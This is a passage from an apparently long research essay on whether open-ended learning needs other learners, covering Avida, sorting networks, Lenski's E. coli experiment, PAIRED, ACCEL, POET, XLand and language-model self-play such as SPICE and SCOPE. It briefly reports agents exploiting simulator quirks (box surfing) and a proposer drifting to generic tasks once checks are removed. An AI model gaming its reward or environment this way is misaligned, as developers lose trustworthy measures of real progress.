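The parasites made complexity level off at a higher value, but they did not keep it rising indefinitely. The nine functions capped complexity at five NANDs, and average complexity seems to have settled below that. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that could already perform EQU, complexity fell at first and then levelled off at about the same value as in the runs that began with NOT.

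### The same function without parasites

EQU can also evolve without parasites. Eleven years earlier, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues had evolved it in Avida by also rewarding programs for simpler functions (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). Performing a function that needed *n* NANDs multiplied a program's energy supply by 2ⁿ, so NOT doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. With these rewards, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

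When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though they tried more different programs on average than populations also rewarded for simpler functions (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). Having some simpler functions rewarded mattered much more than which ones. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two simpler functions, in 36 different combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

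Evolution under a fixed reward also did not always get stuck at the first good solution. In one population, a mutation destroyed a useful function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that lineage produced EQU, and EQU stopped working when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation.

The 23 successes here can't be compared directly with the 17 in the parasite experiment, because the two studies used different starting programs, population sizes and run lengths. But they show that a fixed set of rewards can lead a population to the same complex function that parasites can. To set those rewards, the researchers had to know how difficult each function was. The parasite experiment didn't require ranking the functions, but researchers still had to supply all nine. Neither study shows what happens beyond the functions that researchers listed.

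### Tests that evolve

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, used parasites for a practical problem, designing sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three comparators can sort any three numbers by comparing the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. For example, 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3.

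The smallest known sorting network for 16 numbers had shrunk from 65 comparators in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks, scoring each one on a sample of test cases, and the best had 65 comparators. He then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, scored by how many of them the network at the same location on a grid failed to sort. The best network now had 61 comparators, one more than the record.

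Hillis gave two explanations. First, almost every network passed most of the ordinary tests after a few generations, so the results gave little information about which networks were better. The same loss of signal occurs when a language model always solves a problem. Second, the evolving tests targeted the flaws of any design that became common, which kept the population from getting stuck on an imperfect network.

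The experiment doesn't show that the tests had to evolve. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place, but he described only the evolving version in detail because its results were the most interesting. The problem was also narrow. He gave every network the 32 opening comparators that most of the best designs share, and his encoding required at least 60 in total, so the search could match the record but not beat it.

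On the strict reading of the claim, the evolving tests are a borderline case, like trained environment generators. They can also become too hard, as Cartlidge and Bullock's parasites did. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports results suggesting that less aggressive parasites can help sorting networks evolve.

### Sixty thousand generations in the same medium

The main counter-evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a small, fixed amount of glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample. They can later revive it and grow it in the same flask as its ancestor to directly measure its fitness *w*, which is the evolved bacteria's growth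 rate divided by the ancestor's.

If a constant world is eventually mastered, fitness should level off. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, with *t* as the number of generations:

- Levelling curve: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)
- Power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

In the levelling curve, the fraction *t*/(*t* + 4431) approaches 1 as *t* grows, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007, and the bacteria make half of their total gain in the first 4,431 generations. The power law has no maximum. Its gains also slow down, but once *t* is large, each doubling of *t* raises fitness by about 7%.

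| Generation | Levelling curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.698 | 2.252 |

Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately, while the levelling curve underestimated it.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions using nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. The levelling curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved in both halves of the period.

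This is strong evidence against early mastery, but it doesn't prove that there is no limit. A curve that levelled off at a much higher fitness might look the same over 60,000 generations, and no bacterium can grow infinitely fast. But even millions of generations from now, the power law predicts only growth rates that some bacteria already reach. The shape of the curve also reveals little about its cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that slowing gains alone are barely enough to distinguish between competing explanations of how the mutations interact.

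#### When one population becomes two

The bacteria's surroundings changed even though the medium stayed the same. In 2017, Good and colleagues published an analysis of DNA from the frozen samples. At least nine of the 12 populations had split into groups that affected one another without either driving the other out, as Markov (2017) explains in *Evolution in an unchanging environment*. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that some of these groups coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while mutations continued to spread within each. In at least one population, each group did better when it was rare, which kept both alive.

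The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly isolate a single learner. Each population began as one adapting unit, but most split into two or more groups that were part of each other's environment. On the broad reading, which counts anything that adapts to the learner as another learner, these groups would qualify even though nobody added them.

Lenski and colleagues have good reason to think such interactions don't explain the rise in fitness. Interactions favour bacteria that do well against their current neighbours, and there is no reason to expect this to steadily improve their results against a distant ancestor. But interactions could still explain some of the genetic change. Researchers could test this with Paterson and colleagues' method, by replacing one of the two types with its frozen ancestor at every transfer and measuring how fast the other evolves.

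### What carries over to training

The experiments suggest that a learner can get further in a given time against rivals that respond to it than against rivals that don't. Responsive rivals may also make separate runs turn out differently, although in *Digital Red Queen* the warriors' behaviour converged across runs. A constant task can keep producing improvements for a very long time, but they come more and more slowly. It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI, because these populations evolve by random mutation and selection among thousands or millions of individuals, while most AI training adjusts a single network using calculated updates.

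Fitness can also rise without open-ended novelty. A bacterium that grows slightly faster on glucose than its ancestors is doing the same task better. The power law's success in predicting later fitness from early data even counts against novelty, because it means that fitness isn't becoming harder for an observer to predict. The mutations are much less predictable, since different populations rarely acquire exactly the same ones, but on their own they may be no more interesting than a running total of coin tosses.

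Species could also keep producing novelty without any lasting rise in fitness, as in Van Valen's picture.

The clearest new ability to evolve in the long-term experiment was growth on citrate, a chemical that had been in the medium from the start. Only one of the 12 populations evolved it, and Lenski and colleagues had to leave that population out of the fitness comparison because the standard fitness test no longer worked on it.

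## Environments that are generated or evolved during training

In the evolution experiments, researchers fixed in advance what the learners could achieve, for example by listing nine logic functions for the Avida hosts. An environment generator instead keeps making new worlds while the agent trains, so it is the most direct test of premise 2, the claim that tasks made by designers or programs run out.

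### Endless levels from a fixed distribution

The simplest generators use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from rules and random numbers. The game NetHack creates a new dungeon for each playthrough, and the Procgen Benchmark creates new levels for 16 simple video games. An agent could play either for a very long time without seeing the same level twice.

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) nevertheless classes NetHack as a "static simulator", along with Atari games that start the same way every time. NetHack's levels vary, but the settings that produce them have the same possible values throughout training. Once an agent has learned to explore and solve whatever those settings can produce, it has nothing to learn from another level.

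The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Levels drawn from a fixed distribution are like television static, because level 2,000 is on average no harder to predict than level 1,000. Plain procedural generation therefore fits premise 2, although the agent may take very long to master a large distribution.

Jiang points out that as the number of possible levels grows, a random draw can become far less likely to produce one that the agent can learn from. For example, blocks scattered at random over a grid rarely form the long walls of a maze. An agent can therefore run short of useful levels even though the program can still generate many new ones.

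### Choosing levels by difficulty

One remedy is to generate many levels, test the agent on them and train only on those of the right difficulty. If the agent either passes or fails a level and its chance of passing is *p*, a simple score for the level is

*p*(1 − *p*).

A program that generates levels can score each one by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it. This score is the square of the standard deviation that sets the size of a GRPO update. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90% and to about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. Suppose the agent passes three levels 2%, 40% and 95% of the time. If the program picks levels in proportion to their scores, it will choose them about 6%, 78% and 15% of the time. As the agent improves, the second level becomes too easy and harder ones take its place.

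Jiang's prioritized level replay similarly keeps a store of levels with high estimated learning potential and returns to them during training. On Procgen, it significantly narrowed the gap between the agent's scores on training levels and on unseen levels in 7 of the 16 games. This kind of selection makes better use of the available levels, but it cannot add levels that the generating program could not produce.

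It can also discard useful levels. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge that won none of its battles in one scenario, so *p* = 0 and the scenario scores zero. But recordings showed that the team had gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. A model that can interpret video recommended more training on the same scenario, and the win rate rose to about 80%. This method improves the choice of the next task, but it too chooses from a fixed list of scenarios.

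### PAIRED and the use of regret

A generator can also learn to build levels. The obvious reward for it is the learner's failure, but the surest way to make the learner fail is to build a level that nobody can solve. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoided this with a method called PAIRED, which adds a second agent. Both agents attempt each level separately, and the generator's reward is

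regret = score of the second agent − score of the learner.

The table shows how this changes the generator's incentives, using invented scores.

| Level | Second agent's score | Learner's score | Reward under PAIRED | Reward for making the learner fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Just beyond the learner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

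A generator rewarded only when the learner fails tends to produce impossible levels, while PAIRED rewards its generator for levels just beyond the learner's ability. The second agent also gets more reward for solving a level quickly, so the generator's reward is highest for the easiest levels that the learner still fails. In practice, Dennis and colleagues let both agents make several attempts and compared the second agent's best score with the learner's average.

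In PAIRED's maze experiments, the agent could see only a small area around it. The generator placed the agent, the goal and up to a set number of blocks. Its mazes began with short paths and gradually became more complex. On two difficult mazes designed by people, called Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Learners trained against a generator rewarded only for making them fail succeeded in 10% and 0%, and learners trained on random levels solved neither.

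If a level is solvable but both agents fail it, they both score 0, so regret is 0 and the generator is rewarded no more for that level than for an impossible one. The second agent's ability therefore limits how far the generated levels can usefully exceed the learner's ability.

The theory behind PAIRED also describes an end to learning. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the generator and both agents settle into an equilibrium in which the generator and second agent jointly respond as well as possible, the learner's policy minimises its largest possible regret:

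π = arg min over π of max over θ and π* of [*V*_θ(π*) − *V*_θ(π)].

Here *V*_θ(π) is the score of policy π on level θ, and π* is any other policy. If success and failure are clearly separate and some policy can succeed on every solvable level, the learner will too. This would be excellent for an engineer who wants a reliable robot, but the generator could then not produce a solvable level that the learner fails. The guarantee therefore concerns mastery of a given set of levels and gives no reason to expect endless novelty.

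### Does the generator have to learn?

Frans concluded from the workshop on open-ended learning that agents need generators that never stop learning themselves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) tested a much simpler alternative, ACCEL, which edits levels at random and keeps those on which the learner's regret is high. It starts with empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks at a time, and trains the learner only on the levels it has kept. Later edits build on those levels, so complexity can accumulate.

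ACCEL has no second agent. It estimates regret from the learner's predictions of how much reward it will collect, and gives a level a high score when the learner often does better than predicted. Neither the editor nor the filter learns, yet the levels became harder as the learner improved. The researchers traced one maze through successive edits and tested four saved versions of the agent on it. All four could solve the 27th generation, but only the two most experienced did well on the 63rd.

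The table gives the average success rates on 12 mazes that none of the agents had trained on.

| Source of training levels | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Generator trained to make the learner fail | 5% |
| PAIRED | 39% |
| Random levels | 62% |
| Random levels, with replay of those with high regret | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting with random mazes | 88% |
| ACCEL, starting with empty rooms | 90% |

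ACCEL's agents also solved much larger mazes, 51 squares on each side, in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for agents trained on random levels with replay. The other methods failed on these mazes.

These results show that a generator can produce a good curriculum without learning. They are weaker evidence that learning makes a generator worse, because PAIRED, among other differences from ACCEL, doesn't store earlier levels. When Jiang added such a store to PAIRED in a car-racing game, the tracks became more complex. Without it, the generator often made simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent better than the learner.

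PAIRED may also have had too little training. Jiang notes that the original PAIRED results came after 3 billion steps, while the figures in the table came after about 250 million. Baseline results also vary widely between studies. Learners trained on random levels never solved Labyrinth or Maze in Dennis and colleagues' experiments, but in the ACCEL comparison they solved mazes of the same names 45% and 43% of the time, with large differences between runs.

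ACCEL is a useful test of the strict reading, on which only separate agents with their own rewards can supply open-ended novelty, because it has one learner and no rivals. The experiment shows that such a system can produce harder and harder levels, but not that it can do so indefinitely. ACCEL fits the broad reading, since its filter responds to the learner. Huang and colleagues' 2026 results with adapted software-repair environments also fit the broad reading.

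### POET

The methods described so far try to train one agent that can handle every level. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, aimed for endless invention instead. They argued that rivals adapting to each other in a fixed environment, such as a Go board, could never produce an intelligence that writes poetry or invents mathematics. They believed the environment has to change too, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that other learners are the only source of novelty.

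POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own agent, and the system starts with flat ground and an untrained agent. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate.** Once an agent scores at least 200 on its course, the program can make altered copies of the course, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. **Filter.** The program tests existing agents on the copies and discards any on which the score is below 50 or above 300. It gives priority to the most unusual of the rest, and removes the oldest courses when it runs out of room.
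3. **Train.** Each agent practises on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** The program regularly tries agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the current one, a copy of the visitor takes over.

A score of 230 counts as solving a course. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls.

In one run, training on a harder course helped an agent do better on an easier one. The agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the standing agent moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. With further training it scored 349, while the crouching agent reached only 309 after the same amount of training.

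Transfers like this were common. In each of three runs, POET checked whether to replace an agent about 19,000 times and did so roughly half the time. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest category.

#### Tests against direct training

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn POET's hardest courses without the rest of the system. They trained new agents directly on each of three courses that POET had created and solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The agents had learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling.

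The POET paper also tested a designed curriculum that began with flat ground and gradually increased the obstacles until they matched a chosen course. Given as much training as POET had used to reach that course, the curriculum often worked for the easiest of three categories of difficult courses but failed on the two harder ones. POET had the advantage of exploring many routes at once and being able to move skills between them, while the designed curriculum followed a single route.

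POET had an advantage because the test courses were chosen from those it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The tests still show that a program using random mutation can find a better sequence of tasks than a sensible designer's first attempt.

It is less clear whether POET works without other learners. Its agents never meet on a course, but their abilities determine which new courses pass the filter, and skills are transferred between them. ACCEL trained a single agent in the same kind of walking environment and produced courses comparable in difficulty to POET's with less than 0.5% of the experience. However, its agent was a generalist and solved only 12% of a varied set of extremely challenging courses, while POET trained a specialist for each course. A population of learners therefore isn't necessary for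 generating hard courses, although it may help solve them.

### Enhanced POET and the count of new environments

The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the range of gap widths, which limited the kinds of course it could make. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add units and connections to the network, so the terrain can become increasingly intricate. In theory, such networks can describe any landscape.

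They also needed a way to recognise a new kind of course without listing the kinds beforehand. Their solution was to compare how a course ranks the agents. Suppose three agents come first, second and third on flat ground. Their ranks, scaled to run from 0.5 to −0.5, are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If a course with high stumps reverses the order, the distance between the two courses is

√((0.5 + 0.5)² + 0² + (−0.5 − 0.5)²) ≈ 1.41.

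A course on which the agents rank in the same order as on flat ground has a distance of 0 from flat ground, however different it looks. The program clips very high and very low scores before ranking the agents, because those scores give little information about what an agent could learn. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours among current and past courses.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the new environments that each system created and solved. They included an environment only if it was neither too hard nor too easy when compared with every agent from the run so far, and an agent eventually solved it. The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The count for Enhanced POET rose almost linearly for all 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor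 cores.

The researchers also compared Enhanced POET with direct training on 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. Two learning algorithms could solve some of the early courses, either directly or by practising on versions whose hills grew gradually to full height. On the middle and late courses, both ways of training did much worse than Enhanced POET.

This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies against premise 2. A program kept creating tasks that its agents could learn, and it ran three times as long as its predecessor took to stagnate. But the number of these tasks may overstate how much was new. Because the agents are specialists, a modest change to the terrain could be difficult for all of them even if a more general walker would cross it easily. Training one generalist on all the courses solved by a given point, then testing it on later ones, would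 show how many of the later courses required a new skill.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time agents need for harder courses, and they think the algorithm itself could continue without limit. But they say the count will probably stop rising eventually, once no new course is physically possible for the walker to cross. Enhanced POET is therefore a promising candidate for refuting the strict reading, but the experiment doesn't refute it.

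### XLand and AdA

Two DeepMind projects combined generated worlds with other players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds for up to three players. An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who is trying to stay hidden.

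Reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of these tasks did not produce an agent that did well across them. The researchers therefore changed the mix of tasks as the agents improved, and used each generation of agents as additional players in training the next. The final agent earned some reward in every evaluation task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never trained on.

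Both the tasks and the other players changed in XLand, so its results can't show which mattered more. Stooke and colleagues found dynamic task generation particularly important. That finding favours some kind of adaptation, and therefore the broad reading, but it doesn't show that an agent would have done as well without other players.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA, an agent trained in an expanded version of XLand. The new version added rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together and leave a purple cube behind. The task can hide some of these rules, so the agent has to experiment, and it gets several short trials to use what it learns. On tasks it had never seen, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as trained human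 players.

AdA's training program drew a large pool of tasks at random and then selected from it. One filter checked whether AdA could learn from a task by comparing its performance with that of a policy that did nothing. The other kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Only some of the tasks included other players, so AdA's results don't isolate the effect of other learners either.

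The number of possible tasks is a poor guide to how long the novelty lasted. Hughes and colleagues count 25 billion task variants, while the Adaptive Agents Team gives a figure of more than 10⁴⁰. The smaller number may refer to tasks drawn for the pool. Hughes and colleagues judge that the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Most of the remaining variants presumably required skills the agent already had.

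They blame both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network. Only the first explanation supports premise 2. If the network was too small, a larger agent might have kept learning from the same tasks. AdA's results did improve with both the size of the network and the richness of the tasks. Training larger networks on the same tasks would show how much each limit contributed.

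#### Choosing the world and the opponent together

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a method called MAESTRO that makes the link between rivals and environments explicit. It is for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and it keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately can miss the most useful combination, as these invented regrets show:

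| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.6 | |

Opponent A and Level 2 have the highest averages, but the learner can gain the most from playing Opponent B on Level 2. During training, MAESTRO's laser tag levels gained more walls and brought the players into closer contact, and its racing tracks gained more sharp turns. A generated level can therefore be more useful with a particular opponent, and can reveal weaknesses in the learner that the same opponent would not expose elsewhere. This gives some support to the practical reading, which treats other agents as a rich source of novelty but not the only one.

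### The limit set by the encoding

All these generators search through environments that someone has found a way to describe. This description, called the encoding, determines what the generator can change.

| System | What can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED and ACCEL mazes | Positions of the blocks and the goal | The grid and the aim of reaching the goal |
| POET | Gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness, up to fixed maximums | The walker's body and the reward for moving forward |
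| Enhanced POET | The shape of the ground | The walker's body and the reward for moving forward |
| XLand | The layout, objects, goals and other players | The building blocks of the worlds and the relations that goals can use |
| AdA's version of XLand | The same features, and rules for combining objects | The format of the goals and rules |

In the original POET, mutations could raise the upper limit on a course's gap widths by 0.4 units at a time, up to a maximum of 10, but they could not create new kinds of obstacle. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau after 20,000 iterations to this kind of encoding. Enhanced POET removed the limit on the terrain, but the walker still had two legs and four motors, and its only task was still to cross the course. A richer encoding of the terrain could make walking harder, but it could not require the agent to use a tool or deal with another walker.

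XLand varied the goals as well as the terrain, but its objects came in only three colours and four shapes, and its goals combined a few relations such as "near", "on" and "holding". These parts allow an enormous number of combinations, but a learner that understands the parts and how they combine may be able to handle most combinations without further training.

The encoding also limits competing agents, since the hide-and-seek agents stopped after six stages in a world that nobody changed. This limit is therefore not specific to generated environments, and it doesn't show that adding a learner would solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues propose that learning systems use an inner loop, which trains the agent on the current simulator or data, and an outer loop, which looks for useful experience that the simulator cannot provide. The practical difficulty is building an outer loop that can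 keep extending the simulator.

### Environments written as code

OMNI-EPIC extends the simulator by having a language model write new environments as code. It also uses the model to choose tasks that people would find interesting and that are near the limit of the agent's ability. The generated code can introduce a door, a moving platform or a different goal, whereas POET could only adjust the obstacles its designers had provided.

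A general-purpose programming language can describe any environment that a computer can run, so the practical limits now come from other parts of the system rather than the encoding. The language model has to generate a new idea, write working code and provide a reliable test of success. Pantè and colleagues report that video models proved too unreliable to judge whether the agent had succeeded in OMNI-EPIC. The method also needs a simulator that lets outside code change its worlds, and many existing benchmarks don't allow this.

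If a language model that never changed could supply new and learnable environments without end, it would refute the strict reading. It wouldn't refute the broad reading if the system selected tasks according to the agent's progress, as OMNI-EPIC does. A defender of the claim could argue that the model's ideas come from text written by people who learned from one another. But then the novelty would come from people who learned in the past, and the claim would no longer give an engineer a reason to put other learners in the training run.

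### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the simulator's code with a neural network. Google DeepMind's Genie models, for example, learned from video to generate worlds that respond to a player's actions. An agent can act in such a world even though nobody programmed its objects or physics.

If the network stays fixed while the agent trains, the agent's levels again come from a fixed distribution, as in NetHack. That distribution may be far more varied than NetHack's, but some process still has to choose which worlds to generate and detect when the agent has mastered them. A world model also creates a risk of false novelty. The hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes because of a quirk in their simulator, and an agent inside a world model could likewise learn an endless series of new skills that exploit the network's errors and are useless anywhere else.

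Developers could reduce both problems by retraining the world model on new recordings, including recordings of agents acting in the real world. The generator would then also be a learner. Lasting success with this approach would support the broad reading, but it would be a less clear counterexample to the strict reading than success with a program like ACCEL, in which only the agent learns.

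## Language models that write their own training problems

A single language model can both write problems and attempt them, so it can be the source of its own training tasks. The side that writes the problems is the proposer, and the side that attempts them is the solver. This setup is the most direct current test of the claim because researchers can remove two possible sources of novelty separately. They can freeze the proposer so that it stops adapting to the solver, or they can cut it off from documents and other material from outside the model.

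### The proposer-solver loop

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A filter discards any that are malformed or have no reliable answer.
3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times.
4. The solver earns reward for right answers, and the proposer earns reward for problems of a suitable difficulty.
5. The training program updates both roles, usually with GRPO or a close relative.

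Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, were the first zero-data systems of this kind. "Zero data" means they start without any training problems, but both begin with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

In Absolute Zero, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, a computer runs the program, and the solver has to predict the output. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so harder problems earn more. R-Zero trains two copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver, on questions whose answers aren't checked by running code. It treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one, and the proposer earns most when half of the solver's answers agree with it.

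Both systems improve their models at first, but *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-Zero got worse after three or four rounds, as the share of correct answer labels fell from 79% to 63%. According to the paper, loops without outside material stall because the model trains on its own mistakes, which then compound, and because the proposer has no knowledge that the solver lacks, so it can produce few really new problems.

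*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) likewise describes many such systems as fragile and prone to plateau or collapse within a few rounds. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a batch of problems can look varied while the same types return in later rounds, and problems with different wording can require the same reasoning. These question types recur in the same way as moves in the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

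### Model collapse and drifting conversations

A model that trains on its own output can lose topics even if nothing it writes is wrong. Suppose that 1% of a model's training texts cover a certain topic, and that each text the model writes has the same 1% chance of covering it. If the model writes 100 texts and the next model trains only on those, the chance that none covers the topic is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under these assumptions, a lost topic never comes back. If every later model repeats the process, reproducing the proportions in its own training texts, the topic has a 99% chance of eventually vanishing and a 1% chance of becoming the only topic left.

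Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. Keeping the original texts in every training set prevents the loss in this example, because the topic then never disappears from the data. According to *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), accumulated errors and biases cause a similar collapse when models generate their own tasks.

Model collapse is only indirect evidence about self-play, since a solver learns from rewards and doesn't simply copy text. The proposer is more vulnerable to collapse, because training makes the problem types that earned reward more common, and a type the proposer has stopped writing can't earn reward.

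Conversations between models can also narrow to a few themes. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked without a task, they usually turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and often ended on gratitude and spiritual themes. Neither copy was learning, so this is little evidence about partners that adapt. But it does show that responses from another agent are not enough to sustain novelty, at least when the two agents are identical.

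### SPICE: questions from documents

In SPICE, one model acts as both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer comes from that passage. As the solver, it sees the question but not the passage. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver answers a question correctly half the time, and a small penalty when the question is invalid.

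Liu and colleagues trained four models for 640 steps and compared the results with those of other methods. The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The "fixed proposer" is a larger, 32-billion-parameter model that wrote questions but did not learn.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
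| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 45.6% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 32.4% |

Because win rates in self-play don't measure progress, Liu and colleagues tested saved versions of each role against a fixed version of the other, saved at step 200. Each role had become better at its own task. The fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% against later proposers, and later solvers' success rate against the fixed proposer rose from 55% to 85%.

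In one example, an early version of the proposer read a passage about the sizes of the Sun and Moon and asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later version, given the same passage, invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to use a proportion to find the answer. Since the passage hadn't changed, the extra difficulty came from the proposer's training.

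#### Removing the documents or the partner

In a separate comparison using the smallest Qwen model, SPICE raised the score from 35.8% to 43.9% with documents and to 40.7% without them. The loop therefore achieved about 60% of its gain without outside material, though the model could still draw on everything it had learned from human text before the experiment.

When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but trained only the solver, the solver improved more slowly and by less than when the proposer was trained too. With the same documents but Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer, the model scored 40.7%, compared with 44.9% for the full method. Choosing questions of the right difficulty therefore helped about as much as having documents to base them on.

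Liu and colleagues call the collection "near-inexhaustible", but their experiment was too short to test this. Each step used 128 passages, so on average the model saw each document only about four times. The run doesn't show whether a proposer could still find useful questions in the same documents on the hundredth reading.

### What happens when the proposer stops learning

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how freezing the proposer affects training. It uses self-play for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a plan or a long summary. The proposer starts from a Wikipedia document and can search for more. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the source document, writes a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and uses it to grade the solver. The solver can search for evidence but doesn't see the checklist.

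Each role trained for three rounds of 20 steps. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 39.7 in the first round and to 43.1 by the third. The researchers then repeated the second and third rounds with the proposer frozen as it was after the first. The score rose only 0.8 points, to 40.5, compared with 3.4 points when the proposer kept learning.

This happened because the frozen proposer's questions had become too easy. The solver's average grade on them rose to 0.71, while the learning proposer kept it close to 0.5. The frozen proposer still wrote new questions about the documents it received, so new subject matter alone did not keep the solver learning at the same rate.

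A proposer may also ignore the documents it is given. SCOPE rejects any task that is not about its source document or that refers to people and things too vaguely for the solver to look them up. When Kwan and colleagues removed these checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to the document. By the third round, the solver scored 37.4, slightly below the original model.

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, found a similar effect when training models to call software tools, such as a function that books a flight. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24.9% to 47.8% with a learning proposer and to 41.7% with a frozen one. The gain with the frozen proposer was nearly three-quarters as large, which suggests that in a short run a learning partner can help without being essential.

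Tool-R0 also bears on the strict reading of the claim, which requires separate agents. When the proposer and solver shared one set of weights, the score was only 30.4%. Acikgoz and colleagues think the two roles pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions. But SPICE used shared weights and improved all four of its models, so separate networks are not always necessary.

The smaller Tool-R0 models stopped improving after about three rounds, while a three-billion-parameter model was still improving after five. As with AdA, the learner may limit progress as much as its supply of tasks does.

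### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

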